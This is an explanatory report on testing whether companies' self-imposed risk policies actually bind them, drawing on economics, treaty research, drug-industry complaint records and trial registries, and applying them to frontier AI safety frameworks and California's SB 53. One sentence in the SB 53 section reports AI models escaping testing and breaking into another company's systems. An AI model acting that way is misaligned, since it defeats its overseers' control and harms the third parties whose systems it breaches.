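# How to tell whether a company's self-imposed risk policy binds: methods, evidence and their use on frontier AI developers

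## What it means for a company's own rule to bind

Companies in risky industries often publish rules that limit their own conduct. Drug makers have codes for advertising medicines, chemical manufacturers have a shared programme of safety standards called Responsible Care, and banks cap how much their traders may put at risk. Since 2023 the developers of the most capable AI models have published similar rules, known as safety frameworks, which set out how a company will test its models for severe dangers and what it will do if it finds them. The company that must follow such a rule usually also writes it, interprets it and can change it. Investors, regulators and the public therefore need a way to tell whether the rule changes what the company does or only describes what it would do anyway.

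A rule *binds* when it makes a company act differently from how it would have acted without the rule (the counterfactual). *Compliance* is conduct that matches the text of a rule, whatever the cause. A company that promises not to sell a product it never planned to make complies fully, but the rule is *slack*, meaning that it doesn't change what the company does. A company can also break a rule that binds it. If it would have done no testing without the rule, promises six weeks of it and then does four, the rule has still changed its conduct.

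Nobody can observe the counterfactual. Every method of finding out whether a rule binds is a way of estimating it.

### The price of a limit

Economics gives the definition a form that takes numbers. Let *x* stand for the company's choices, such as when to release a product and how long to test it. Let π(*x*) be the resulting profit, *r*(*x*) the resulting risk, and *R* the limit the company has set itself. The company then solves this problem:

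maximise π(*x*) subject to *r*(*x*) ≤ *R*

π\*(*R*) is the highest profit the company can reach when its risk limit is *R*. The *shadow price* of the limit, λ, is the rate at which that profit rises as the limit loosens, λ = dπ\*/d*R*. If the company's preferred plan is already within the limit, loosening the limit adds no profit, so λ is zero and the rule is slack. If the company would take more risk without the limit, λ is positive and the rule binds. "Profit" has to cover everything the managers care about, including lawsuits and their own consciences, so a very careful company may have a slack rule simply because it is careful.

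Suppose an AI developer promises to give outside testers six weeks with every new model before release, and each week of delay costs it $20 million in lost revenue (the figures are invented). Model A cannot go on sale for eight weeks because the company is still installing the computers to run it. The testing fits inside those eight weeks, so cutting it to five weeks would save nothing and the shadow price is zero. Model B could go on sale in two weeks, so the rule delays it by four weeks at a cost of $80 million, and the shadow price is $20 million a week. The company has complied with the same rule both times. An outsider who knew only that model A came out in week eight and model B in week six might well conclude that the company had taken more care over A.

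The example leaves out the rule's possible effect on planning. The computers for model A may have been late because managers knew that the testers needed six weeks and saw no reason to hurry. If so, the rule did change the company's conduct, but months earlier.

The formal model also assumes that the company will keep its rule, and calculates only what that would cost. Whether the company does keep it depends on what it expects to lose by breaking it, through fines, departing customers, resignations or closer regulation. If that expected loss is $100 million, the company keeps the rule for model B, where doing so costs $80 million. It breaks the rule for a model C, also ready in two weeks but worth $40 million a week, because keeping it would cost $160 million. The rule therefore binds only when keeping it costs something, but less than breaking it would. A long record of keeping the rule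 at low cost is weak evidence of what the company will do when keeping it costs more than breaking it.

### Five histories of one rule

The same six-week promise can turn out in at least five ways.

| History | What the company does | What an outsider sees |
|---|---|---|
| Slack | Waits six weeks or more, as it would have done anyway | Compliance |
| Kept at a cost | Holds back a finished model until the testers are done | Compliance, and perhaps a missed launch date or a rival pulling ahead |
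| Breached | Releases the model after two weeks | A deviation, if the dates of testing and release are both public; otherwise nothing |
| Reinterpreted | Decides that an upgraded model is not a "new" one and releases it after two weeks | An unchanged text and an argument about a word |
| Rewritten | Changes six weeks to two, then releases the model | Compliance with the rule in force; the change is plain only to someone who has the old version |

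A slack rule, which requires only what the company would have done anyway, looks nearly identical from outside to a rule that the company gives something up to follow. Only evidence that the company gave something up can distinguish them, such as a launch plan with an earlier date, a dispute between safety and sales staff, or revenue that went to a competitor. A deviation, meaning an observed act or omission that conflicts with the text of the company's own rule, is easier to interpret, but it shows only that the rule failed to hold completely on that occasion.

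Reinterpretation is the hardest case to score, because vague wording lets managers sincerely believe they have complied. Rewriting is ambiguous because the company may have learned that testers find nothing after the second week, or it may have wanted model B on the market. One rule can also pass through several of these histories. It may be slack for years and build up a record of full compliance, until the company changes it in the first month when keeping it would cost money.

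### Cheap talk and costly signals

Until a rule is tested in a hard case, outsiders have only the company's promise to go on. Economists call a statement *cheap talk* if the speaker faces no penalty for making or breaking it. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in 1982 that how much a listener can learn from such statements depends on how far the speaker's and listener's interests diverge.

Suppose a company's true carefulness lies between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and only the company knows it. A regulator wants to grant the company freedom equal to its carefulness. The company wants 0.1 more, and each side's loss grows with the square of the distance from what it wants. If the regulator believed exact figures, every company would have a reason to exaggerate, so the regulator can't rely on them. A coarser report can still be informative. Companies below 0.3 report "low",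 all others report "high", and the regulator responds with the average of each group, 0.15 or 0.65. A company at exactly 0.3 wants 0.4, which is midway between the two responses, so it gains nothing by switching reports. If the gap between what the two sides want grows from 0.1 to 0.25, this arrangement also fails, and the regulator does best to ignore the company's report.

A promise can carry more information if it is hard to make or damaging to break. *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (von Stein, 2005) describes both possibilities for governments that sign treaties, and both apply to companies. A government can tie its hands by making a promise so public that breaking it later would damage its reputation. Alternatively, a treaty can set an entry requirement that only governments already inclined to comply find worth meeting. An AI developer ties its hands when it tells customers and staff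 in plain words which models it will not release. It meets an entry requirement when it has to hire a testing team before anyone will take its framework seriously. The difference matters for measurement because hand-tying gives the company a reason to behave differently afterwards, whereas an entry requirement separates careful companies from careless ones and may leave the conduct of both unchanged.

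### Easy promises

Political scientists have argued for thirty years over whether treaties change what states do, a problem with the same structure as whether a company's own rule binds it. By the early 1990s a group of scholars had observed that states mostly keep their treaties with little enforcement, and had concluded that enforcement hardly matters. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, replied with a story. A school board member counts mistakes at fifteen concerts in her own district, which has cut orchestra rehearsals by 75 percent, and at fifteen in a rival district that has cut nothing. She finds equally few in both and decides that rehearsals are useless, overlooking that an orchestra with less rehearsal time picks easier music.

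States also choose which treaties to join, so Downs and colleagues proposed judging a treaty by its depth, meaning how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. They suggested estimating that counterfactual roughly from either the state of affairs at signature or a projection of the earlier trend. They also modelled why deeper treaties should need stronger enforcement. In their numerical example, two countries would each charge tariffs of 100 percent without a treaty, and each can punish cheating by suspending the treaty. As the agreed cut gets larger, the temptation to cheat rises faster than the benefit of the treaty. The threat of a two-period suspension is enough to sustain a cut of 5 percent, but even the threat of a permanent suspension cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37 percent.

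The historical record fits this fairly well. The interim agreement from the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks froze the number of American and Soviet land-based missile launchers when the United States was building none, and it let the Soviet Union finish those under construction. Most of the cuts in ozone-destroying chemicals came before states ratified the Montreal Protocol. The Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s, by contrast, was highly ambitious, and its signatories broke it repeatedly. Japan's cruiser *Atago*, for example, exceeded its announced size by 20 percent. The arms treaties from the end of the Cold War are harder to reconcile with the argument. One of them cut strategic warheads by 40 percent with no provision for punishment. Downs and colleagues answer that the Soviet political system was collapsing, so earlier Soviet behaviour is a bad baseline. That is plausible, but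 it also shows how much the argument depends on which counterfactual the analyst chooses.

We therefore cannot tell from a compliance rate alone whether a promise was easy to keep or was demanding and kept anyway. This is harder to judge for companies, which write their own rules, than for states, which must at least negotiate their treaties with other states.

### Selection and constraint

If companies with a published rule behave better than companies without one, the rule may have constrained them. Or there may be a *selection effect*, meaning that the companies that made the promise were already different in a way that explains both the promise and the conduct. The most fully worked-out example of how hard it is to tell these explanations apart concerns Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's founding treaty. A state that accepts it commits to letting people change money freely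 for ordinary international payments, such as paying for imports. Acceptance is voluntary, and the Fund neither rewards states for accepting nor punishes them for declining.

In the data, which cover up to 133 states from 1967 to 1997, signatories restricted such payments in about 26 percent of the yearly observations and non-signatories in about 76 percent. Beth Simmons, in a 2000 article, allowed for measurable differences between the groups, such as economic growth and reserves, and still found signatories up to 27 percentage points less likely to impose restrictions. She took this as evidence that going back on its word damages a government's reputation more when it has made a legal commitment.

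von Stein looked at what states did before they signed. The share with restrictions fell from 70 to 31 percent in roughly the last four years before signature, and in those years future signatories already behaved like signatories. The Fund, moreover, tended to invite states to sign once they had removed their restrictions. Her statistical model allowed the unmeasured causes of signing, such as a government's devotion to open markets, to influence restrictions as well. With that correction the effect of the commitment shrank to 13 points in a state's first year without restrictions and to almost nothing afterwards.

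Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, objected that a commitment can both select willing governments and constrain them, since even a willing government will sometimes want to back out. Governments may also behave well before signing because they are about to commit, much as the testing rule might have caused the late computers for model A. They also found a technical fault in von Stein's estimator, and showed that her correction for selection explained only a small part of the gap between the two results. Removing the correction, with all else unchanged, moved the first-year estimate from 9.8 to 13.7 points. Most of the gap came from other choices, such as how to allow for the time since a state's last restriction. They then paired signatories with non-signatories that had the same record of restrictions and similar economies, and estimated an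 effect of 24.2 points in the year after signing, with a wide 95 percent confidence interval of 3.9 to 43.1.

More than a decade later, Braumoeller, Marra and colleagues (2018), in *Flexible Causal Inference for Political Science*, reanalysed the data with a method that also allows for unmeasured causes but makes weaker assumptions about their statistical form. They estimated that the effect was 5.9 points for the states that signed and would have been 10.5 points for those that did not, and found that it lasted about ten years. In their view, both sides had been partly right, because the states that signed had less to change but signing still changed them a little.

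So signing accounts for an estimated 6 to 27 points of the raw 50-point gap, depending on the method. Even with selection, a promise can be useful to outsiders because it can reveal which companies are careful. But that information goes out of date. Von Stein concluded that if the conditions that led a state to sign were to change, the commitment would do little to constrain it. For a company, such a change could be a new chief executive or a rival's sudden lead.

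### Safety frameworks at AI developers

In 2023, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, proposed that AI developers adopt risk policies, and the first company policy appeared that September. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish one, and four more joined later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) listed twelve published policies as of December 2025, from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. METR's online index, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, listed six companies that had made the Seoul commitment, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, as not having published a policy.

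Most of the frameworks require stronger measures once a model reaches a *capability threshold*, a set level of dangerous ability. One of Anthropic's thresholds, for example, was the ability to give significant help to people with basic technical training who want to make and use biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. The measures are called *safeguards*. Some protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, against theft. Others keep users from exploiting the dangerous ability. Under OpenAI's two levels, a model at the "High" threshold needed safeguards before release, and one at the "Critical" threshold needed them during development.

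Some frameworks also promise that the developer will stop if its safeguards are not good enough. METR counted nine frameworks with conditions for halting a release and eight with conditions for halting development. The six companies with both were Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft. These promises would have the highest shadow price of any in the framework if they ever applied, but they require nothing of the developer until a model crosses a threshold. If all of a developer's models are below the threshold, its perfect compliance with a promise to pause is no evidence that it would pause.

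The wording of a rule also determines which of the five histories an outsider could recognise. Meta committed to stop development if a model reached its critical threshold and the company could not reduce the risk. OpenAI committed not to release a model at the High threshold until the risks were "sufficiently minimized", which lets the company judge what is sufficient and leaves room for reinterpretation. xAI's framework described thresholds and procedures that the company "may utilize", so not using them would hardly count as deviating from the framework.

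### California's SB 53

These documents were fully voluntary for their first two years. California changed that with Senate Bill 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025 and which took effect in January 2026. The statute, which AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces in full, puts its main duties on developers with yearly revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Such a company must write a framework for catastrophic risks, publish it, and comply with it. The framework must describe, among other things, the company's thresholds, safeguards and use of outside assessors. The company still decides where the thresholds lie and how strong the safeguards must be, but the state can now fine it for failing to follow its framework.

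The fine is at most $1 million per violation, and only the Attorney General can sue for it. An earlier version of the bill set the maximum at $10 million, according to a California Assembly committee analysis. In the invented example above, model B earns $1 million in less than nine hours. If the fine were the only penalty for a breach, it would hardly widen the band in which a rule binds. A lawsuit also brings bad publicity and can force a company to hand over internal documents, which may deter it more than the fine. Such a lawsuit is a realistic prospect. The California Attorney General's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) announced a suit accusing OpenAI of developing and testing models without the safeguards needed to protect the public.

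The law is weaker on detection. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a paper from an advocacy group that wants stricter rules, objects that the law provides no systematic way to verify compliance and leaves enforcement dependent on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. The statute does protect some whistleblowers, since it forbids developers to retaliate against employees in safety roles who report violations or serious dangers to the authorities. Large developers also take a legal risk if they make materially false or misleading statements about whether they follow their frameworks, because the statute forbids such statements unless they were reasonable and made in good faith.

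The law makes public some of the evidence needed to judge whether a framework binds, but keeps other evidence confidential. A company that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days, which makes rewriting easier to see. When it releases a model, it must also publish summaries of its risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. If it blacks out passages, it must keep the full text for five years. Developers also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from models they use internally and reports of serious incidents, but both are exempt from public records requests.

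Before 2026, testing whether a framework bound a developer meant asking what the developer would have done without it. A developer that follows its framework now may be doing so because of its own promise or because of the California statute, and its conduct alone will not show which. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, notes that the California law has already inspired similar ones in New York and Illinois, so fewer developers remain outside the reach of any such law to serve as a comparison.

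The statute also gives companies a motive to promise less. When a broken promise can bring a fine, the safest framework for a company has high thresholds and weakly worded commitments, so a rise in compliance after January 2026 could come from better conduct or from easier rules. Companies do not always seek weaker rules. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, reports that OpenAI, which had opposed the law, asked for a tougher one after its own models escaped testing and broke into Hugging Face's systems. But asking for a tougher law commits a company to little. Stronger evidence would be a company tightening its own framework, in terms precise enough to make a violation clear, while a finished model was waiting for release.

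## Complaint records and trial registries in the drug industry

Deviations are the most direct sign that a company's rule has failed to hold, and the drug industry has two large public records of them. The first is the rulings of the bodies that police the industry's advertising codes. The second is the registries where researchers state what a clinical trial will measure before it begins, so anyone can compare the plan with the published results.

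### Complaints about drug advertising

The British drug industry's trade association adopted an advertising code in 1958, and its Swedish counterpart followed in 1969. Each association set up a system that hears complaints, rules on them and collects a charge from companies it finds in breach. Medicines regulators in both countries leave much of the policing of drug advertising to these systems.

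*Complaints, Complainants, and Rulings Regarding Drug Promotion in the United Kingdom* (Zetterqvist, Merlo and Mulinari, 2015) examines British and Swedish complaint records from 2004 to 2012. The British body received 933 complaints and found 597 cases in breach. The Swedish bodies received 916 and found 536, so each country averaged more than one breach a week. Most breaches concerned misleading claims. The bodies treated 100 of the British cases and 101 of the Swedish ones as particularly serious. Forty-six companies committed at least one serious breach, and seven committed more than ten each. After three successive rulings against it, for example, Bayer still claimed that its impotence drug Levitra worked rapidly.

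Between 2009 and 2012 the charges averaged €765,000 a year in Britain and €447,000 in Sweden, only about 0.005 and 0.014 percent of drug sales. They exist to pay for the complaints system. The *Annual Report 2025* of Britain's Prescription Medicines Code of Practice Authority (PMCPA) states that its charges "are not fines". A member company that accepts a ruling now pays £5,000 for each matter in breach. The PMCPA regards bad publicity as its main sanction, but publicity comes late. Cases took an average of three months in 2004, according to the University of Bath, and complaints made in 2024 took an average of a year.

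Zetterqvist and colleagues concluded that self-regulation had failed to deter frequent and sometimes serious misconduct. The repeat offences support this conclusion, and the pattern has continued. About half of the 81 companies with rulings of the most serious kind received them in at least two different years, according to Fierce Pharma's *‘Persistent and severe misconduct’ triggers call for reform of UK drug marketing*, which covers a later study of the British records up to 2021. However, the code may still restrain companies even if they often break it.

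Britain and Sweden found similar numbers of breaches in very different ways. Swedish companies must send copies of their printed and online advertisements to an examiner, whose own monitoring produced 430 complaints, 47 percent of the Swedish total. Britain's PMCPA also had a duty to monitor advertising, but its monitoring produced only two complaints. Health professionals made 370 complaints in Britain and 68 in Sweden, while the medicines regulators made 7 in Britain and 99 in Sweden. Current and former employees made 45 in Britain and none in Sweden. Only companies' complaints about one another made up a similar share in both countries, roughly a quarter of the total.

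### The missing denominator

The number of breaches on a public record is the product of three quantities:

*C* = *N* × *b* × *d*

*N* is the number of advertisements and other promotional acts, *b* is the share of them that break the code, and *d* is the chance that a breach leads to a ruling. Only *b* measures how well companies follow the code, but a complaints body usually publishes only *C*. In this invented example, two industries break their codes equally often:

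| | Industry A | Industry B |
|---|---|---|
| Promotional items a year (*N*) | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Share that break the code (*b*) | 5% | 5% |
| Actual breaches | 500 | 500 |
| Chance that a breach leads to a ruling (*d*) | 20% | 2% |
| Breaches on the public record (*C*) | 100 | 10 |

Industry A, which has an examiner and watchful competitors, looks ten times worse on the public record than industry B, which has neither. Trends can mislead in the same way. If A halved its breach rate to 2.5 percent but also opened a confidential complaints line that doubled the chance of a ruling, its count of rulings would stay at 100 despite the improvement.

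Complaint counts vary widely between countries. Lexchin (2023), in *Complaints about Violations of Voluntary and Pharmaceutical Industry-Run Medicine Promotion Codes*, found 47 complaints under Canada's two codes in the ten years to 2021, whereas Britain's PMCPA received between 87 and 148 a year from 2018 to 2020. Some of that gap may reflect a real difference in conduct, since one of the Canadian bodies screens advertisements before publication. Lexchin attributes the low count mainly to weak codes, closed administration, poor monitoring and light penalties. Competitors made 40 of the 47 complaints, and none came from inside a company. Mulinari, Pashley and Ozieranski (2024) compared Britain with 30 European complaints bodies and likewise judged that most other countries were missing or failing to report misconduct. A high count can therefore reflect good detection.

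Changes in how complaints are counted can also distort trends. The number of PMCPA cases that went forward fell from 130 in 2023 to 119 in 2024, although the recorded total of complaints rose 77 percent, from 149 to 264. Before 2024, the annual figures left out nearly all the complaints that staff rejected at first sight.

In Sweden the volume of advertising also changed. Between 2004 and 2012, the number of items that companies sent to the examiner fell from 4,693 to 2,715. The yearly number of breaches fell by only 23 percent, so breaches per item rose by roughly 30 percent. That ratio is crude, because some breaches involved conduct other than advertisements.

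To get a better denominator for the breach rate, Zetterqvist and Mulinari (2013), in *Misleading Advertising for Antidepressants in Sweden*, collected every antidepressant advertisement that the country's main medical journal printed from 1994 to 2003. They found 722 printed advertisements, 124 of them distinct. The complaints bodies had upheld 23 cases against these advertisements, which suggests a breach rate of 19 percent of the distinct ones. But one ruling often applied to several versions of an advertisement. When the researchers traced each condemned claim through the journal, they found such claims in 47 distinct advertisements (38 percent) and 247 printed ones (34 percent).

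This rate still depends on what the complaints bodies chose to condemn. They never objected to the general claims of effectiveness in 16 of the distinct advertisements, which typically said that 75 percent or more of patients responded to the drug. In the trials that companies had submitted to the Swedish regulator, the average response rate was 48 percent. The charges added about 11 percent to the cost of the offending advertisements. If companies had nothing else to lose, misleading was profitable whenever it raised an advertisement's value by more than 11 percent of its price. The median time from first printing to ruling was 15 weeks, and one company kept printing its claim for 88 weeks after the deadline to stop.

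Random sampling would measure the breach rate without relying on complaints. If an examiner drew 400 items at random from either industry in the table and found 20 in breach, the estimate would be 5 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 3 to 7 percent. Sampling works for printed material, but not for what a sales representative tells a doctor in private.

### How COMPare matched plans with results

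A registry of planned trials supplies a denominator from the start, because it records each plan whether or not anyone complains. A trial measures *outcomes*, such as blood pressure after twelve weeks or deaths within a year. Its main conclusion rests on one or two primary outcomes, and it usually has a longer list of secondary ones. Researchers who can choose what to report after seeing the data can present chance results as findings. If researchers test a useless drug on 20 independent outcomes, the probability that at least one passes the usual 5 percent test of statistical significance is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 percent.

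*COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019) checked all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in late 2015. All five journals were listed as endorsers of CONSORT, guidelines under which authors should report every planned outcome and disclose any change made after the trial began.

For each trial, a researcher looked for a protocol, the full written plan, dated before the trial started. If none was public, the researcher used the last version of the registry entry from before the start date. The researcher then listed the planned outcomes and searched the article and its appendices for each one, accepting different wording if the substance matched. A second researcher checked the result, and a senior clinician then repeated the work with them. If the authors had declared a change, the researchers counted it as correct reporting. Checking each trial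 took between one and seven hours.

Only 9 of the 67 trials needed no correction. Of the 97 planned primary outcomes, the trial reports presented 74 correctly, listed 4 as secondary and left out 19. They also left out 367 of the 818 planned secondary outcomes and added 365 outcomes without disclosing that these were not in the plan.

One team of trial authors objected that COMPare counted every date on which researchers measured depression or anxiety as a separate outcome, which gave their trial 21 undeclared additions. The objection is partly valid for the totals, which a few trials with many measurement dates can inflate. But the rule is well founded, because authors who can choose the date afterwards can choose the most favourable one. The objection also doesn't explain why 13 trials omitted a primary outcome altogether.

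Goldacre and colleagues sent the journals a correction letter for each of the other 58 trials, and the journals published 23. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* published none. *The Lancet* published 16 of 20, after an average of 150 days. The *BMJ* and *Annals of Internal Medicine* posted all of theirs online, and the *BMJ* formally corrected one trial report.

Editors at the *New England Journal* replied that they "do not, and never have, required authors to comply with CONSORT", although the journal is on the list. They also blamed a lack of space for the missing outcomes, although their authors had added an average of 2.9 undeclared outcomes per trial. They pointed out that any interested reader could compare the documents, but this can take up to seven hours. Editors at *Annals* preferred protocols to registry entries as a record of the plan, but none of the five *Annals*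 trials had a public protocol from before the trial began.

COMPare's team was a party to these disputes, so its account of them is not neutral. But it published its coding sheet for every trial, which let critics check the work, and it acknowledged two errors among 756 discrepancies.

In a companion paper, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) analysed replies from 20 teams of trial authors. Some argued that it was enough to fix the outcomes before anyone saw which patients had received which treatment. That is a reasonable defence against the charge of picking results, but outsiders cannot easily check who saw what and when, and CONSORT asks only that authors disclose the change. Others cited protocols that were not public and differed from their registry entries. One trial had three conflicting sets of planned outcomes from about the same time, so its authors could have reported any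 of them and claimed to have followed a plan.

Endorsing CONSORT barely bound the journals. Joining the list required almost nothing of them, and when they broke the guidelines, the usual consequence was a letter that they could decline to print.

### Voluntary and legal duties to publish

COMPare could check only trials published in journals, whereas a registry also reveals trials whose results never appear. In 2015 the World Health Organization called for the results of every trial to be public. Goldacre (2015), in *How to Get All Trials Reported*, welcomed this as an unambiguous standard but argued that enforcing it would take audits. American law goes further for the trials it covers. Their sponsors must post results on the public registry ClinicalTrials.gov within 12 months of collecting the final data on the primary outcome. *Assessing compliance to reporting mandates in glioblastoma-related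 clinical trials* explains that a 2016 rule enabled the authorities to fine sponsors that do not.

Nicholas DeVito, Seb Bacon and Ben Goldacre reported in *The Lancet* in 2020 that sponsors had posted results for 64 percent of the 4,209 trials then due under this law, and had done so on time for 41 percent. The rate was far lower where posting was voluntary. *Clinical trial reporting performance of thirty UK universities on ClinicalTrials.gov* examined trials that the universities had registered there, with results due by October 2020. About 90 percent, or 1,468 trials, had no results on the registry, and the authors counted only four of these as covered by the American law. Only 26 trials met the World Health Organization's standard.

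The comparison probably overstates what the law achieved. Drug companies, which run many of the trials under the American law, have staff for such paperwork, and universities may publish in journals instead. *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities* found registry results for 46 percent of 1,091 trials but journal articles for 69 percent. Even so, more than half of the trials under the American law missed the reporting deadline, despite possible fines.

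### A register of planned AI evaluations

A count of alleged violations of AI safety frameworks would have the same defect as the complaint records, because critics would find the most to allege against the developer with the most outside testers and the most detailed publications.

Comparing plans with results is more promising, but for AI models there is no dated plan to compare with the results. Developers report their tests in system cards, which they publish with their models. Their frameworks mostly describe kinds of testing and general thresholds, not the exact tests that a particular model will undergo. California's SB 53 does not require developers to list their tests in advance. If a developer ran twelve tests and reported only the eight with reassuring results, its system card would look the same as if it had run only those eight.

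A public register could close this gap. Before testing began, the developer would file an entry naming the model, each test and its version, who would run it, and the score that would count as reaching a capability threshold. The entry would also need to fix the test conditions, including the number of attempts at each task. A model that solves a task in 20 percent of attempts has an 89 percent chance of solving it at least once in ten independent attempts. A developer that could choose between one attempt and ten after seeing the results could therefore put the same model on either side of a threshold.

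Suppose a developer registers ten tests. Its system card reports seven of them, including one run with a single attempt instead of the planned ten attempts, and adds two unplanned tests. A checker using COMPare's method would record six tests as correctly reported, one as altered, three as dropped and two as silently added. The developer could still improve its tests, because changes it declared and explained would count as correct.

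Some plans would be too sensitive to publish because they could reveal dangerous knowledge or an unannounced product. For these, the developer could publish only a *hash*, a short code computed from the plan's text, and give the full plan to a regulator or outside evaluator. Any later change to the text would produce a different code.

The medical experience suggests further requirements. Each model should have one authoritative entry, so that a developer cannot choose among conflicting plans. The entry should exist before anyone decides whether to release the model, so that models used only inside the company stay visible, just as registration keeps unpublished trials visible. Standard fields would make checking easier. *Institutional dashboards on clinical trial transparency for University Medical Centers* describes a project that already tracks seven registration and reporting practices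 using both automated and manual searches. Someone other than the developer would also need the power to demand corrections, which COMPare's team lacked.

A perfect match between the register and the system card would show only that the developer had complied with its registration. The registered tests could still be easy, and the most careful developers would probably volunteer first. Medical registries spread largely because leading journals announced in 2005 that they would not consider unregistered trials. AI developers do not need a journal's approval to release a model, but governments and other large customers could have a similar effect by refusing to buy models whose tests were not registered in advance.

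## Checking AI developers' conduct against their published frameworks

AI developers' safety frameworks are public and dated, so outsiders can compare them with what the companies later do, even though the companies do not register their tests in advance. This is harder than COMPare's work on clinical trials because a framework mixes firm promises with descriptions and hopes, so a checker must first decide which sentences make promises that the company could break.

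### Coding a framework clause by clause

Social scientists use the word *coding* for sorting texts or conduct into fixed categories. For a safety framework the work has seven steps:

1. Choose the governing document, in the version in force on the day of the conduct, and save a copy.
2. Split it into clauses that each contain one duty. A promise to test a model and publish the results makes two clauses, since a company can keep one and break the other.
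3. Mark each clause as testable or not.
4. Write down what would count as a breach before looking at what the company did.
5. Collect the public evidence, such as system cards, release dates and reports from outside testers.
6. Have two people code every clause separately. Four codes are enough: kept, breached, no evidence, and dependent on a disputed reading.
7. Publish the codes, the coders' disagreements and the company's reply.

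The third step can remove much of the text. Four commitments from OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the document the company wrote to comply with California's SB 53, show the range:

| Commitment | What would count as a breach | Who could find out |
|---|---|---|
| Publish material changes to the framework, with reasons, within 30 days | A changed text with no explanation on day 31 | Anyone with the old version |
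| Assess the framework at least once every 12 months | A year without an assessment | People with access to company records |
| Encrypt the weights of unreleased models | An unencrypted copy | People with access to company systems |
| Apply "appropriate" safety mitigations | Nothing definite | Nobody |

Outsiders can check only the first. The second and third are precise, but the evidence is inside the company, so an outside coder should enter "no evidence" for both, even if the company is probably doing what it promised.

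Deciding in advance what counts as a breach guards against hindsight. A checker who already knows that a company released a model without some safeguard will tend to interpret vague wording to fit their opinion of the company.

Two coders are better than one, but a simple percentage of agreement can flatter them. Suppose they code 50 clauses as kept or not kept. Each marks 40 as kept, and they agree on 42 of the 50, or 84 percent. Two people who handed out the same numbers of marks at random would agree on about 68 percent (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). A statistic called *Cohen's kappa* expresses the agreement beyond chance as a share of the most that was possible:

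κ = (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.5

The coders achieved only half of the possible agreement beyond chance, so it is worth checking the eight disputed clauses before trusting the total.

### Ratings of what frameworks contain

Published scores for AI developers often grade the text of their frameworks, although they look like compliance rates. Late in 2025, researchers scored twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 percent. A company that adopted the best practices of all its peers would have scored 54 percent. Anthropic's score means that its framework contained about a third of what the researchers thought a good framework should contain, not that the company kept a third of its promises. The researchers also found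 many commitments too vague for anyone to determine whether a company had kept them.

A developer that promises almost nothing can easily get a poor grade for its framework's text and a high compliance rate, because it has few promises to break. Making many exact promises would improve the grade but give the developer many more chances to fail. Averaging the grade and the compliance rate into a single score would hide both results.

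The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) assesses both companies' safety frameworks and their conduct. For its summer edition, seven reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. Anthropic came first with a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. Four of the indicators concern safety frameworks, for which Anthropic received a B−, OpenAI a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. Others concern conduct, such as whether a company lets outsiders test its models before release. The framework grades also reflect more than the companies' own documents. Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai each received a D− although neither had published a framework, which the institute said largely reflected Chinese regulation.

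The reviewers judged that the public messages of leaders at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI diverged from how those companies behaved, and that this made stated commitments "an unreliable proxy for actual safety practice". This is a strong panel's informed opinion, but it is not based on a clause-by-clause check. The institute averages the reviewers' grades and keeps the individual ones confidential, so readers cannot see how much the reviewers disagreed.

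### The White House commitments

The largest attempt to score companies' conduct checks it against promises older than most of the frameworks. In 2023, fifteen AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, on matters such as testing models for dangers and protecting their weights from theft. Apple joined in 2024. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the text. For each of the 480 pairs of company and indicator, they searched the company's own public documents up to the end of 2024.

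The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and Apple lowest, at 13 percent. The companies did worst on the security of model weights, where the average was 17 percent and eleven of the sixteen scored zero.

Those numbers depend heavily on how the researchers treated silence. A company scored 1 if its documents showed that it had met the indicator. It scored 0 if the documents fell short or if the search found none. The score therefore multiplies two things:

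*s* = *k* × *e*

Here *k* is the share of indicators that the company meets, and *e* is the share of those for which it has published adequate evidence. A company that meets 80 percent of the indicators and documents a fifth of those scores 16 percent, the same as a company that meets 16 percent and documents them all.

This matters most for weight security, because companies have good reasons not to describe their defences against thieves. The commitment has three indicators, so the sixteen companies make 48 company-indicator pairs, and a score of 17 percent means that about 8 had adequate public evidence. If every zero counted as unknown, that score would become a range from 17 to 100 percent, and the overall average a range from 53 to 100 percent. Even the lower ends depend on the companies having described themselves truthfully, since Wang and colleagues excluded press reports, leaks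 and outside analysis.

They acknowledged that only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, obliged companies to publish anything. They defended the rule on the grounds that companies which make prominent public promises should show how they keep them, and that each company controls its own score by deciding what to disclose. Those reasons justify the score as a measure of accountability, but it is too harsh as a measure of compliance. A safer rule for compliance is to count silence as a breach only where the clause itself promises publication.

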